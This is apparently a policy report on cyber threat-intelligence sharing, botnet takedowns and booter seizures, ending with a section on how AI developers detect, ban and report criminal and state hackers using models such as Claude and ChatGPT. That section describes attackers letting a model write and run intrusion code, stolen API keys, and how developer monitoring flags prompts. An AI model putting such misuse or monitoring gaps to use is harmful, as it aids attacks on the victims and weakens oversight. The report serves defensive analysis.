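With regular quotas, members quickly notice when a company isn't reporting (the middle column of the table). A large security firm finds new malware every day, so other members don't have to guess whether a quiet company has nothing to report.

A quota is easier to set for quantity than for value, so a member could hand over routine material and keep its best discoveries for its own customers. Quotas also suit some businesses better than others. A retailer that suffers one serious break-in in ten years could never meet a daily target. AI developers are somewhere in between, because they see suspicious accounts all the time but uncover large criminal operations much less often. A quota based on how many accounts they ban would reward them for banning more people.

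### Many readers, few contributors

The government's own system, Automated Indicator Sharing, had no such quota. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in 2016. An organisation signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects that server to its security equipment. It then receives new indicators from the government's server in real time and can send its own back. A firewall could in principle automatically block a criminal's server minutes after another participant reported it.

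In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six non-federal organisations were contributing to the programme, although many more were connected. Gordon and colleagues had predicted roughly this. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the programme as mainly a way to distribute indicators from government agencies.

The department's inspector general audited the system several times. In a 2020 report covering 2017 and 2018, the auditors found that the numbers of participants and indicators had grown, but that CISA had made limited progress in improving their quality. They blamed the small number of contributors, a shortage of staff and delays in upgrading the technical standard. Many indicators came with too little context for an analyst to judge whether blocking them was safe.

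A 2024 audit found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one important federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns about its own system. The network was meant to pool knowledge from across the country but had relied heavily on one source. The audit also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting new contributors.

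The audits show that legal protection and working technology did not produce much sharing through this channel. They don't show that the Act failed, because it also protected companies that shared with each other, and the auditors did not count those exchanges.

### How much do different defenders know?

Sharing is worthwhile only if participants know different things. Two studies of threat feeds, the lists of indicators that companies buy or download, suggest that they do.

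*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li et al., 2019) compared 47 lists of suspicious network addresses and eight lists of malware fingerprints. It measured how many indicators (addresses or fingerprints) each list contained, how many appeared nowhere else, how quickly new ones were added, and how much of the known malicious activity the lists covered. Most indicators appeared on only one list. Even combined, the lists of addresses that scan the internet for weaknesses covered only a small part of the scanning the researchers observed independently. Some lists also included addresses belonging to large content delivery networks, which many ordinary websites share, so blocking every address on those lists would have blocked legitimate sites too.

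*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the expensive feeds of two leading commercial vendors and found almost no overlap between their indicators, or between theirs and those of four large free feeds. Even for 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5 to 4 percent. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one was on average a month behind the other.

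These results are a good reason to share, since each company evidently sees things that the others miss. But if two well-funded vendors' lists overlap so little, there are probably many more indicators that neither has found, and combining the lists would not reveal those.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. Poor coverage bothered these customers less than the researchers expected. Their scarcest resource was analysts' time, so they preferred a few well-explained indicators to a long list that someone would have to check. Rewarding volume can therefore make users worse off, which is one reason it is sensible for the Cyber Threat Alliance to give extra credit for context.

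### Sitting down with the government

CISA tried a more personal approach in August 2021 with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which brings security and technology companies together with federal agencies to plan for attacks and respond to them. Four months later, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, logging software used in thousands of products. The JCDC gave companies already working on the problem a place to exchange information with each other and with officials.

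Enthusiasm then faded. Participants complained that they did not know how CISA chose members or what it expected of them. In early 2024 Politico reported that many outside experts had stopped contributing. Some blamed poor management, and others worried about being caught up in conservative attacks on the agency. Like Automated Indicator Sharing, the JCDC had no minimum contribution, so members who lost interest could stay without sharing anything.

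An older arrangement, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), gave companies that run power, water and telephone networks a legal setting for meeting officials. American law normally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and publish their records. A water company that discussed its weaknesses under those rules could reveal them to people who might exploit them. The Department of Homeland Security set up CIPAC in March 2006 and exempted it from that law, according to CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter*.

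President Trump's administration abolished CIPAC weeks after he returned to office in 2025, according to Smart Cities Dive. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* describes owners and operators who felt blindsided, many of whom lost access to threat intelligence and support they relied on. Sharing was still allowed, but the government had removed the meetings where much of it took place. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) points out that officials and companies had to manage without a formal framework for more than a year.

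The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), came on 1 July 2026. It has councils for individual sectors, cross-sector threats, industry and regions. CISA manages it and appoints the members. It is exempt from the open-meetings law, as CIPAC was, although CyberScoop presents the exemption as a key difference between them.

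Industry mostly wanted the meetings back, although earlier in the year CyberScoop had reported uncertainty about how far the new body would protect companies from liability. Companies also have reason to be cautious because one secretary of homeland security closed the last forum and another opened this one, so a future secretary could close this one too. A company that doubts the meetings will continue has less reason to say anything awkward in them now, which corresponds to a lower value for the next round in the illustration.

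### A law that keeps expiring

Congress passed the 2015 Act for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. It lapsed for about six weeks during that autumn's government shutdown, and again for a few days at the start of February 2026. The Act's protections still covered information that companies had shared before each lapse, but not information they shared during it. Congress then extended the Act to 30 September 2026. Another temporary funding law moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

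Very few people in Washington oppose the Act itself. The obstacle to a long extension is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act. Paul objects to what he regards as censorship by CISA the agency, which contacted social media companies under President Biden about false claims on elections and COVID-19. He will accept a long extension only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing platforms to restrict speech. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the Act. Two of the bills to renew the Act would also rename it.

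Peters has introduced two bills to extend the Act to 2035, one of which would have protected companies retroactively for the period when the Act had lapsed. A House committee unanimously approved its own extension to 2035, but the full House has not voted on it. The Trump administration's senior cyber officials also want a simple renewal.

Congress could also extend the information-sharing law through the annual defence bill. On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked it to include a ten-year extension in the bill. They argued that AI lets attackers exploit a new flaw so quickly that defenders need to warn each other without waiting for legal advice. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that only the House version of the bill contains the extension.

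On 7 December 2026 the Act was still in force but due to expire in four days. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that Senate leaders were preparing a large package that would fund the government into early 2027 and might include the defence bill. House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill, and it was not clear that either would pass in time. A week earlier, Trapnell (2026) had written in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the most likely outcome was another temporary funding law, lasting until February or March. If Congress attaches the Act to that law, as it has before, companies will face the same uncertainty in the spring.

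### Did the lapses stop anyone sharing?

The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might become less willing to share and that the market for providing cybersecurity services to other companies "may collapse" without the Act's explicit permissions. The business groups' letter also linked the speed of sharing to the legal certainty the Act provided.

Nothing so dramatic seems to have happened. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. This is one person's impression, and his members are unusually committed to sharing because their own rules require it. But Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act, so he had no obvious reason to play down the damage.

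His account fits the worked game quite well. If a lapse raised the cost of sharing from 4 to 8, two companies that value the next month at 0.9 of this one would keep sharing, but two that value it at 0.6 would stop. New partners are more likely to be in the second position because they have less reason to expect a long relationship. If the Act mainly helps newcomers, its absence would do little visible harm at first, but years later there would be fewer sharing groups because some would never have formed.

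Nobody appears to have measured this, and doing so now would be difficult. McKay (2026) reported in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that CISA has lost roughly a third of its staff and scaled back its help to infrastructure operators. Daniel has noticed fewer alerts from the agency and attributes this to a lack of staff and money. Companies that receive less from the government may also send less back, regardless of the law.

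Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act unchanged for a few years and use the time to update it for AI. He thinks a good lawyer could fit much of what AI companies need to share into the existing definitions, but he would add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers. The Congressional Research Service raises the more drastic possibility of requiring some companies, such as cybersecurity firms and cloud providers, to share what they know. That would deal with companies that receive information but don't share any. But it would not require them to look for threats, and Gordon and colleagues found that even firms that have to share everything will spend too little on finding things out.

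## 2016–2026: international police operations and their measured effects

Sharing information about a botnet helps companies protect their customers, but the criminals keep their servers. Since 2016, police in several countries have increasingly seized those servers on the same day, and have sometimes also removed malware from victims' computers. A change to American search warrant rules and regular coordination in Europe made these operations easier.

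### One judge instead of 94

American judges could usually authorise a search only within their own district. A botnet's infected computers may be anywhere in the country, so agents might have needed a warrant from each of the 94 federal districts to search them all. The US Department of Justice complained that botnets might be "too big to investigate".

On 1 December 2016 an amended Rule 41, the federal rule on search warrants, came into force. Coppage explains in *The New Rule 41* that a judge can now authorise a remote search outside the district if someone has used technology to hide where the computer is, or if the case concerns hacking that has damaged computers in at least five districts.

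The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2016) objected that the Constitution requires a warrant to describe the particular place officers will search, and that one remote search could affect many innocent people. It also feared that agents would search computers abroad without going through the treaties governments use to request legal help from each other. The department answered that agents would have to meet the same constitutional tests and that only the choice of court would change. The department described the text fairly, but the change made mass searches practical, and most of the computers in a botnet belong to its victims.

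In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant from a Texas judge to delete hundreds of web shells from Microsoft Exchange email servers without first asking the owners. Web shells are small programs that hackers leave behind so they can get back in. Ten years earlier, the FBI had wanted written consent before removing the Coreflood malware from anyone's computer.

### Planning in The Hague

A Texas warrant has no force in Amsterdam or Kyiv. Two EU agencies in The Hague, Europol and Eurojust, coordinate most of the European side of these operations, though neither can arrest suspects or seize servers itself. Europol helps police forces compare evidence and share it in real time. Eurojust brings together the prosecutors and judges who have to approve each country's part.

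Avalanche was a network of servers that criminals rented to spread malware and hide their own machines. German police had investigated it for more than four years when, on 30 November 2016, investigators and prosecutors from 30 countries took part in arresting five people and seizing 39 servers. Hosting companies took another 221 servers offline after receiving abuse notices. With help from the Shadowserver Foundation and domain registries, the police also seized, blocked or sinkholed more than 800,000 domain names, compared with the 277 covered by Microsoft's first suit, against Waledac.

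### Emotet: a police file in the criminals' update

Emotet first appeared in 2014 as malware for stealing bank details. Its operators later turned it into a loader, which is malware that installs other malware, and sold access to infected computers to ransomware gangs. In 2017 Emotet disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million. The district called the local FBI office, which began the American investigation.

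The German investigation started with a server in Brazil whose logs anyone could read. The logs led police to a server in Germany. According to *Gefangen im Netz* (Bertram, 2022), a talk by one of the Frankfurt prosecutors, this server was a dead end. But police analysts found better leads in the malware itself, and wiretaps on many other servers followed. The investigation took two years and involved eight countries, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021).

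Emotet's infected machines connected to numeric addresses that kept changing, so the police had no list of domain names to seize. They took over the servers instead. Several hundred existed around the world, in layers, but Krebs on Security (2021) reported that two of the three main ones were in the Netherlands. The takeover went roughly like this:

1. Police gained access to the Dutch servers and replaced the Emotet software there with a file of their own.

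2. On 26 January 2021 police in the participating countries acted together. They seized other servers, 17 of them in Germany, and searched a suspect's home in Ukraine, so that the operators could not rebuild from whatever remained.

3. Emotet's operators had programmed infected machines to fetch updates automatically. The machines now fetched the police file, which cut them off from the operators and connected them to a police server.

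4. The police recorded the machines' addresses and sent them to national response teams, so that internet providers could warn the owners.

5. At 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's own clock, the file shut Emotet down and stopped it from starting again.

The Emotet operation was new in putting replacement software into the criminals' own update and in doing so in many countries at once. But the FBI had already replaced Coreflood's servers and sent the infected machines a stop command in 2011, so Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) overstated the novelty when it called this approach "unique and new".

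The number of victims depends on what one counts. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* puts the number of apparently infected computers at about 1.6 million between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States. The German police counted just over 50,000 systems that connected to their server after the takeover. The first figure covers more than nine months and counts network addresses, not machines. Some owners had also presumably cleaned their computers by January. But the gap is large enough that the police file may have missed many computers.

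The German police waited three months before removing Emotet. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes their explanation that they needed the time to collect evidence and identify infected systems, so that owners could do a full clean-up. Emotet's customers had often installed other malware on the same computers, and the police file did not remove it. Tripwire, a security company, pointed out that if Emotet quietly disappeared, owners might never learn of the infection and so have no reason to look for other malware. The wait therefore made sense if the warnings reached people before 25 April, though many such warnings had achieved little after Conficker.

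### Permission to change a stranger's computer

The Frankfurt prosecutors had no law written for this kind of operation. Bertram describes a "hybrid" court order that combined an ordinary seizure with the use of technical means and covered systems investigators had not yet discovered. For the rest, the prosecutors relied on further seizure orders and an implied power to do what a seizure requires. Dutch police had a new law that let them hack into computers, so the Germans sent the Netherlands a formal request for help. They also sent requests to Ukraine and Lithuania. Before sending each request, they worked out the wording with colleagues in the receiving country so that it would be lawful there.

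The American affidavit stressed that foreign officers had replaced the malware on servers in their own countries, and said that the action touched only what Emotet's operators had installed, not the computers' owners' information. American computers still downloaded the replacement file, and it was unclear which country's courts could have heard an owner's complaint if something had gone wrong.

Critics in Germany welcomed the result but argued that the federal police had probably exceeded their powers. Germany has since written a law to grant such powers. The government's cybersecurity bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), lets the two federal police forces ban the operation of a dangerous system, redirect or block its traffic, and read, delete or change data connected with an attack. They may take the traffic and data measures without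 telling the people affected, and even where they can't avoid affecting third parties. They have to limit any changes to the relevant data as far as the technology allows, and reverse them afterwards where possible. dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) reported that both houses of parliament approved the law in November.

The bill requires a court order when police enter a private computer without consent in a way that lets them collect data. The application has to identify the connection or device, which is easy for one suspect's laptop but awkward for a botnet with a million victims. As drafted, the bill does not seem to require an order when police delete malware without collecting data. This would give police a reason to design tools that collect as little as possible, but no judge would check beforehand whether the deletion might break something.

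### TrickBot: two attacks without a common plan

In October 2020, three months before the Emotet operation, Microsoft and the US military both attacked TrickBot, another botnet that ransomware gangs relied on. Microsoft got a court order, as it had against earlier botnets, and announced that it and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, had sent infected machines false settings that pointed them away from the botnet's real servers. The two apparently did not coordinate, and neither operation included arrests.

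TrickBot was still running in late January 2021, according to Krebs on Security. Better coordination might not have made the takedown succeed, since TrickBot's operators replaced lost servers quickly and were mostly out of reach. But a false setting shows an operator that someone is inside the network, so Microsoft then had to find the servers of people who were already alert. In the Emotet takedown, the police took over the update system and seized the other servers at the same time.

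TrickBot's survival also helped Emotet return. In November 2021, ten months after the takedown, computers infected with TrickBot began downloading a new version of Emotet.

### How Emotet, Qakbot and Lumma came back

The new Emotet was smaller. By March 2022 the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, far fewer than the earlier 1.6 million, though Lumen counted differently and over a shorter time.

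In August 2023, the FBI took down the Qakbot botnet by sending infected machines an uninstaller. More than 200,000 of the roughly 700,000 infected machines were in the United States. PYMNTS's *Largest U.S.-Led Operation Takes Down Qakbot Botnet and Malware* links the fees the administrators had collected to about $58 million in ransoms. The US Department of Justice also seized almost $9 million in cryptocurrency. The security firm Zscaler gave technical help, and Microsoft, Shadowserver and others helped notify victims. But the FBI announced no arrests, and in December, less than four months after the takedown, Microsoft saw a small new campaign of Qakbot emails aimed at the hotel industry.

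Lumma was an infostealer, malware that copies passwords and other data from a computer for criminals to sell. In May 2025 Microsoft counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers over two months and obtained a court order covering about 2,300 domains. The Justice Department seized the control panel that Lumma's customers used, and Europol and a Japanese cybercrime centre acted against servers in their regions. Companies including Cloudflare and ESET also helped. The security firm Trend Micro found that by July the number of accounts Lumma's users were targeting had almost returned to its usual level.

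Lumma did decline that autumn, after someone, perhaps a rival, published what they said were the names and personal details of its operators. Customers moved to competing products, including StealC. The exposure seems to have hurt Lumma more than the seizures had, but it probably helped the public less, because people's passwords were still for sale.

The three recoveries can't be compared on a common scale, because one was measured by a batch of emails, another by a count of machines and the third by a count of targeted accounts. No one can say what would have happened without the takedowns, either.

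### Operation Endgame

Police responded to these returns by planning to strike again. Operation Endgame, which Europol and Eurojust coordinate, had its first public round in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported four arrests in Ukraine and Armenia. Its main rounds so far are these:

| Round | Targets | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several loaders, including Bumblebee and TrickBot | More than 100 | More than 2,000 |
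| May 2025 | Bumblebee, DanaBot, Qakbot, TrickBot and others | About 300 | About 650 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 |

Several targets returned after police action. The May 2025 round of Operation Endgame was aimed partly at groups that had re-emerged after the first round, according to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*. DanaBot was also a target in May and had resurfaced by November, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. Police took down StealC's servers in June 2026. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that they found another 102 to take down less than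 five months later.

Endgame targets suppliers because one loader or infostealer serves many gangs. A ransomware gang that loses its own servers can rent others, but if its supplier disappears, the gang and the supplier's other customers all have to find new ways into victims' networks. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) describes this as striking at the heart of "cybercrime as a service". But customers can switch suppliers, as Lumma's did, so the approach works best when police hit several competing suppliers in the same week, as recent rounds have tried to do.

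The police also attack suppliers' reputations. Criminals who pay for malware want it to work and don't want the police to identify them, but a seized server may hold the customer list. Endgame's website carries videos that mock suspects and invite others to get in touch, and police have put several suspects on Europe's most-wanted list. A supplier can replace a server in a day but may need much longer to persuade customers that the police don't control the new one.

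Private companies do much of the technical work. Cyber Daily lists CrowdStrike, Lumen and the malware-tracking project Abuse.ch among more than 30 public and private partners in the November 2025 round. Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether criminals have stolen their passwords, also took part. Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026) reports that Microsoft joined the June 2026 round, in which investigators recovered 27 million stolen logins and flagged cryptocurrency worth more than €41 million. The Dutch police removed malware and hidden access from infected WordPress sites and notified the owners, who still had to change their passwords. Police and their partners cleaned another 681 sites in November.

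Those figures measure police activity and don't show whether fewer people became victims. They also count a server that cost a criminal a few dollars a month the same as one that held the only copy of a customer database.

### What happened when police seized the booters

The best measurements come from a different market, the booters that sell denial-of-service attacks, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. *Assessing the Aftermath*, by Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, tracked two waves of seizures. The researchers had helped the police choose the targets, so they had no obvious reason to understate the effects.

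On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters. Twenty-five of these came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually under almost the same name. On 5 May 2023 the FBI seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which it had targeted before. All 11 came back, in a median of 42 hours.

To see whether attacks fell, the researchers used two years of weekly counts from four sources. Two were networks of decoy servers that attackers try to use to amplify their traffic. The third was the security company NETSCOUT, whose customers share alerts, and the last was the booters' own advertised totals, which the team collected every Monday. A statistical model estimated what each count would have been, given the trend and the time of year, and compared this with what happened. Converting the model's coefficients into percentages gives these results for the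 first wave:

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after | Estimated fall | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 3–62% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | 13–63% |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks only | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 4–26% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | 5–20% |

Booters commonly use UDP traffic. TCP attacks, NETSCOUT's other main category, did not fall significantly, which is consistent with the seizures having affected booters in particular.

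The effect lasted about six weeks at most. That may be an overestimate, because attacks often drop around Christmas, and two of the four sources also showed a significant dip in December 2021, when there was no such operation. The second wave had no significant effect in any of the four sources. An earlier study, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), examined five months of traffic at a large internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction after the FBI seized 15 booter sites in December 2018.

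The booters that returned after the first wave had lost 80 to 90 percent of their visitors, but the total number of attacks recovered, so customers had evidently gone elsewhere. Two large booters that accounted for more than half of the advertised attacks survived both waves, and new small ones opened. A seizure can therefore ruin a particular booter's business without doing much to reduce attacks overall.

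Police also tried to reduce demand. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, but these attracted only about 7,000 visits in two months and were mostly inactive after a week. The agency's search advertisements in 2017 and 2018 had worked better. They cost a few thousand pounds and told British users that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks in other countries rose, but the effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped. Members of a large hacking forum now seem more worried about arrest than five years earlier, and few still claim that booters are legal. This change in attitudes may matter more over time than six weeks of fewer attacks.

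### An illustration: ten weeks to rebuild

Suppose the operators of a criminal service need ten weeks to rebuild it after a takedown. One takedown a year keeps the service down for 10 of 52 weeks, or about 19 percent of the time. One takedown a quarter keeps it down for 40 weeks, or about 77 percent, and leaves the operators only three weeks to earn money before the next one. These numbers are invented, but they show why police might prefer four modest operations to a single large one.

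The least realistic assumption is that rebuilding always takes ten weeks, because operators learn to do it faster. After the first wave of seizures, the median booter that bought a new domain needed eight hours to get its site running there, and after the second wave only two. If each strike halved the rebuilding time, four strikes would keep the service down for 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 weeks, or 36 percent of the year. If a booter took 42 hours to return, as in the second wave, quarterly strikes would keep it down about 2 percent of the time, and weekly strikes only 25 percent. The same arithmetic applies when an AI developer bans an account, since the criminal may need only minutes to open another.

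The sum also treats a service as either fully up or fully down, and ignores its competitors. If customers can switch to another service at once, keeping one down 77 percent of the time may not prevent any crime. Other errors make repeated strikes look less useful than they are. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never returned, and those that did had lost most of their visitors. A supplier who expects another seizure in three months may also decide that the business isn't worth rebuilding, which is the main hope behind Endgame. There is little evidence of this so far. Some booter operators did advertise their code for sale or look for legal work, but the second wave drove nobody out of the business.

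Police also cannot strike the same target whenever they like, because operations can take years to prepare. The Emotet operation took two years and Avalanche more than four. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) describes a similarly long effort before police and CrowdStrike broke up Sality on a single day in August. Authorities had been working together on Endgame since 2022, two years before its first public strike. During the preparation, police often cannot warn victims, even though the criminals keep infecting people, because a warning could also reach the suspects.

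A team that stays together can prepare one strike while it carries out another. Endgame's first two rounds in the table were a year apart, and its last two were five months apart. But each round has mostly hit different malware, so more time passes between strikes on any one supplier. Striking the same suppliers repeatedly would take more investigators. Germany expects its new powers to require another 264 staff at the Federal Criminal Police Office alone, costing about €34 million a year.

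## 2024–2026: AI developers ban accounts, publish reports and sue

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had cut off five hacking groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used OpenAI's models for routine work such as translating documents, researching targets and fixing code, and the companies had seen no new kind of attack. Microsoft had tracked the groups for years, and OpenAI could close their accounts without either company needing a warrant.

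OpenAI and Anthropic have since published regular reports on misuse. Anthropic's most detailed report, released in September 2026, covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and work on weapons.

### From a suspicious prompt to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides a case into six steps:

1. Staff learn of suspicious activity from automated tools, Anthropic's enforcement team, outside partners or public sources. One case, about Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

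2. Investigators review what the user was doing with Claude, Anthropic's model, and how.

3. If the evidence allows, they work out who is behind it. Users sometimes make this easy. People working for three Iranian propaganda bodies repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were.

4. Anthropic bans the accounts.

5. It uses the findings to improve its detection tools, policies and safeguards.

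6. It shares what it has learned with governments, other investigators and the public "when relevant".

Microsoft has described the first steps in more detail for Azure, the cloud service through which it sells OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), software scores prompts and answers for harmful content and looks for patterns, such as how often a customer triggers a warning. An employee may then read the flagged material. If the employee confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain unless the abuse is severe or repeated.

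Microsoft kept prompts for up to 30 days, and some approved customers could turn off the monitoring. An investigator who received a tip six weeks after a crime might therefore find no transcript.

A developer's power to ban comes from its contract with the customer, and no outsider has to read the evidence for a ban. In the Waledac case, a judge at least read Microsoft's evidence before the botnet's domain names went offline.

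### Watching a spy at work

Anthropic numbers the groups it tracks, and GTG-20006 is the Russian-speaking espionage group whose software rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic considers its findings about the group consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The group used AI for nearly every stage of its work, so Anthropic could see its target lists, its preparations for fraudulent emails, the commands it ran inside victims' networks and how it sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-parts manufacturers and took more than 300,000 national identity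 records from a North African government agency. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine.

Botnet investigators rarely had this much information. A sinkhole shows which computers are already infected, but Anthropic could also see whom the group planned to attack. A developer with that information can warn people before a break-in. In its account of this case, Anthropic doesn't say whether it warned any of the targets directly.

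### Stealing data with the victim's own key

ShinyHunters is a loose group of criminals who steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several suspected affiliates using Claude, each with their own tools. They gave the model a broad goal, such as finding customer records in a network they had entered, and let it write and run the programs it needed.

They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. Another affiliate broke into a single software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. One attacker also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies it extorted.

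The affiliates stole AI access keys too. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In an unrelated case, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. A developer can cancel a stolen key in minutes once someone notices the theft.

A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, moved from stealing from hotel-booking and financial companies to stealing from the AI industry. The attacker stole keys from one AI vendor and then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The attacker mainly wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed.

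### What Anthropic published and whom it told

The detail Anthropic gives about sharing varies from case to case.

| Case | Indicators published | Recipients Anthropic mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage (GTG-20006) | Names of its malware for Windows, Android and iPhones, with a list of indicators | Authorities and industry partners, "where appropriate" |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Places where they stored stolen data, Telegram groups, network addresses | Government authorities, industry partners and victims |
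| Paid influence network run from France | A sample of about 70 fake news sites and their social media accounts | Industry partners |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Details of the operator, the scripts and the format of the stories | Social media platforms and other partners |

"Where appropriate" could mean a full technical file on the day of the ban or a short email a month later. Public indicators also come late. The September report includes cases from as far back as December, so some attackers had months to abandon the network addresses it lists. A company can still search its old logs for those addresses and find break-ins it missed. To stop ongoing attacks, developers have to share information privately, and rivals now do some of this through the Frontier Model Forum.

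### 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show whether misuse is getting worse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic employees, looked for trends in 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the nonprofit MITRE. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much damage followed or could have followed. Traditional risk formulas multiply such parts, so a user who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding the parts gives that user a score above zero, but the score does not predict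 whether an attack will succeed.

About two-thirds of the users got help writing malware. Only 54 used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28). The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second.

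Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise. How they chose the accounts may also explain some of it. Anthropic banned more than these 832 accounts, and Guru and colleagues picked the ones with enough detail to match the activity to the catalogue. If investigators gathered more detail per case later in the year, the typical account would look more dangerous even if users had not changed. The researchers also conclude that more hackers are using AI, but a rising percentage within a selected sample can't establish that. To check it, an outsider would need the total number of bans in each half of the year.

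The result for the 54 users is also less striking than it looks, because the scoring apparently gives extra weight to techniques such as moving through a network.

The study's most useful finding for threat sharing is that ATT&CK has no entry for software that chains the stages of an attack together and chooses the next step with little human direction. Such software set apart the highest-scoring user, an espionage group that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users did. Companies that exchange reports in ATT&CK's vocabulary have no standard way to warn each other about this kind of software. Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE.

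### A front in Latin America

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russians controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America and mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the centre's local employees apparently did not know who was behind it, and much of what it published seemed to be their own research.

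Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. The Iranians placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. OpenAI banned both groups' accounts and shared information with the relevant authorities.

Internal reports can reveal plans that a social media company would never see, but people writing to their boss have reason to exaggerate. The operators said news outlets had picked up their false stories. Outsiders can check that claim by looking for the articles, although they can't easily tell whether readers believed them.

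The ban took away the Russians' help with writing reports. It did not close the research centre or dismiss its staff.

### What outsiders can check

Some of the evidence in these reports doesn't depend on trusting the developer. Anthropic matched text written by Claude to an identical public post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was involved in the Central African case. Microsoft's analysts described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its account of GTG-20006. Spies and criminals almost certainly use commercial AI models for real operations.

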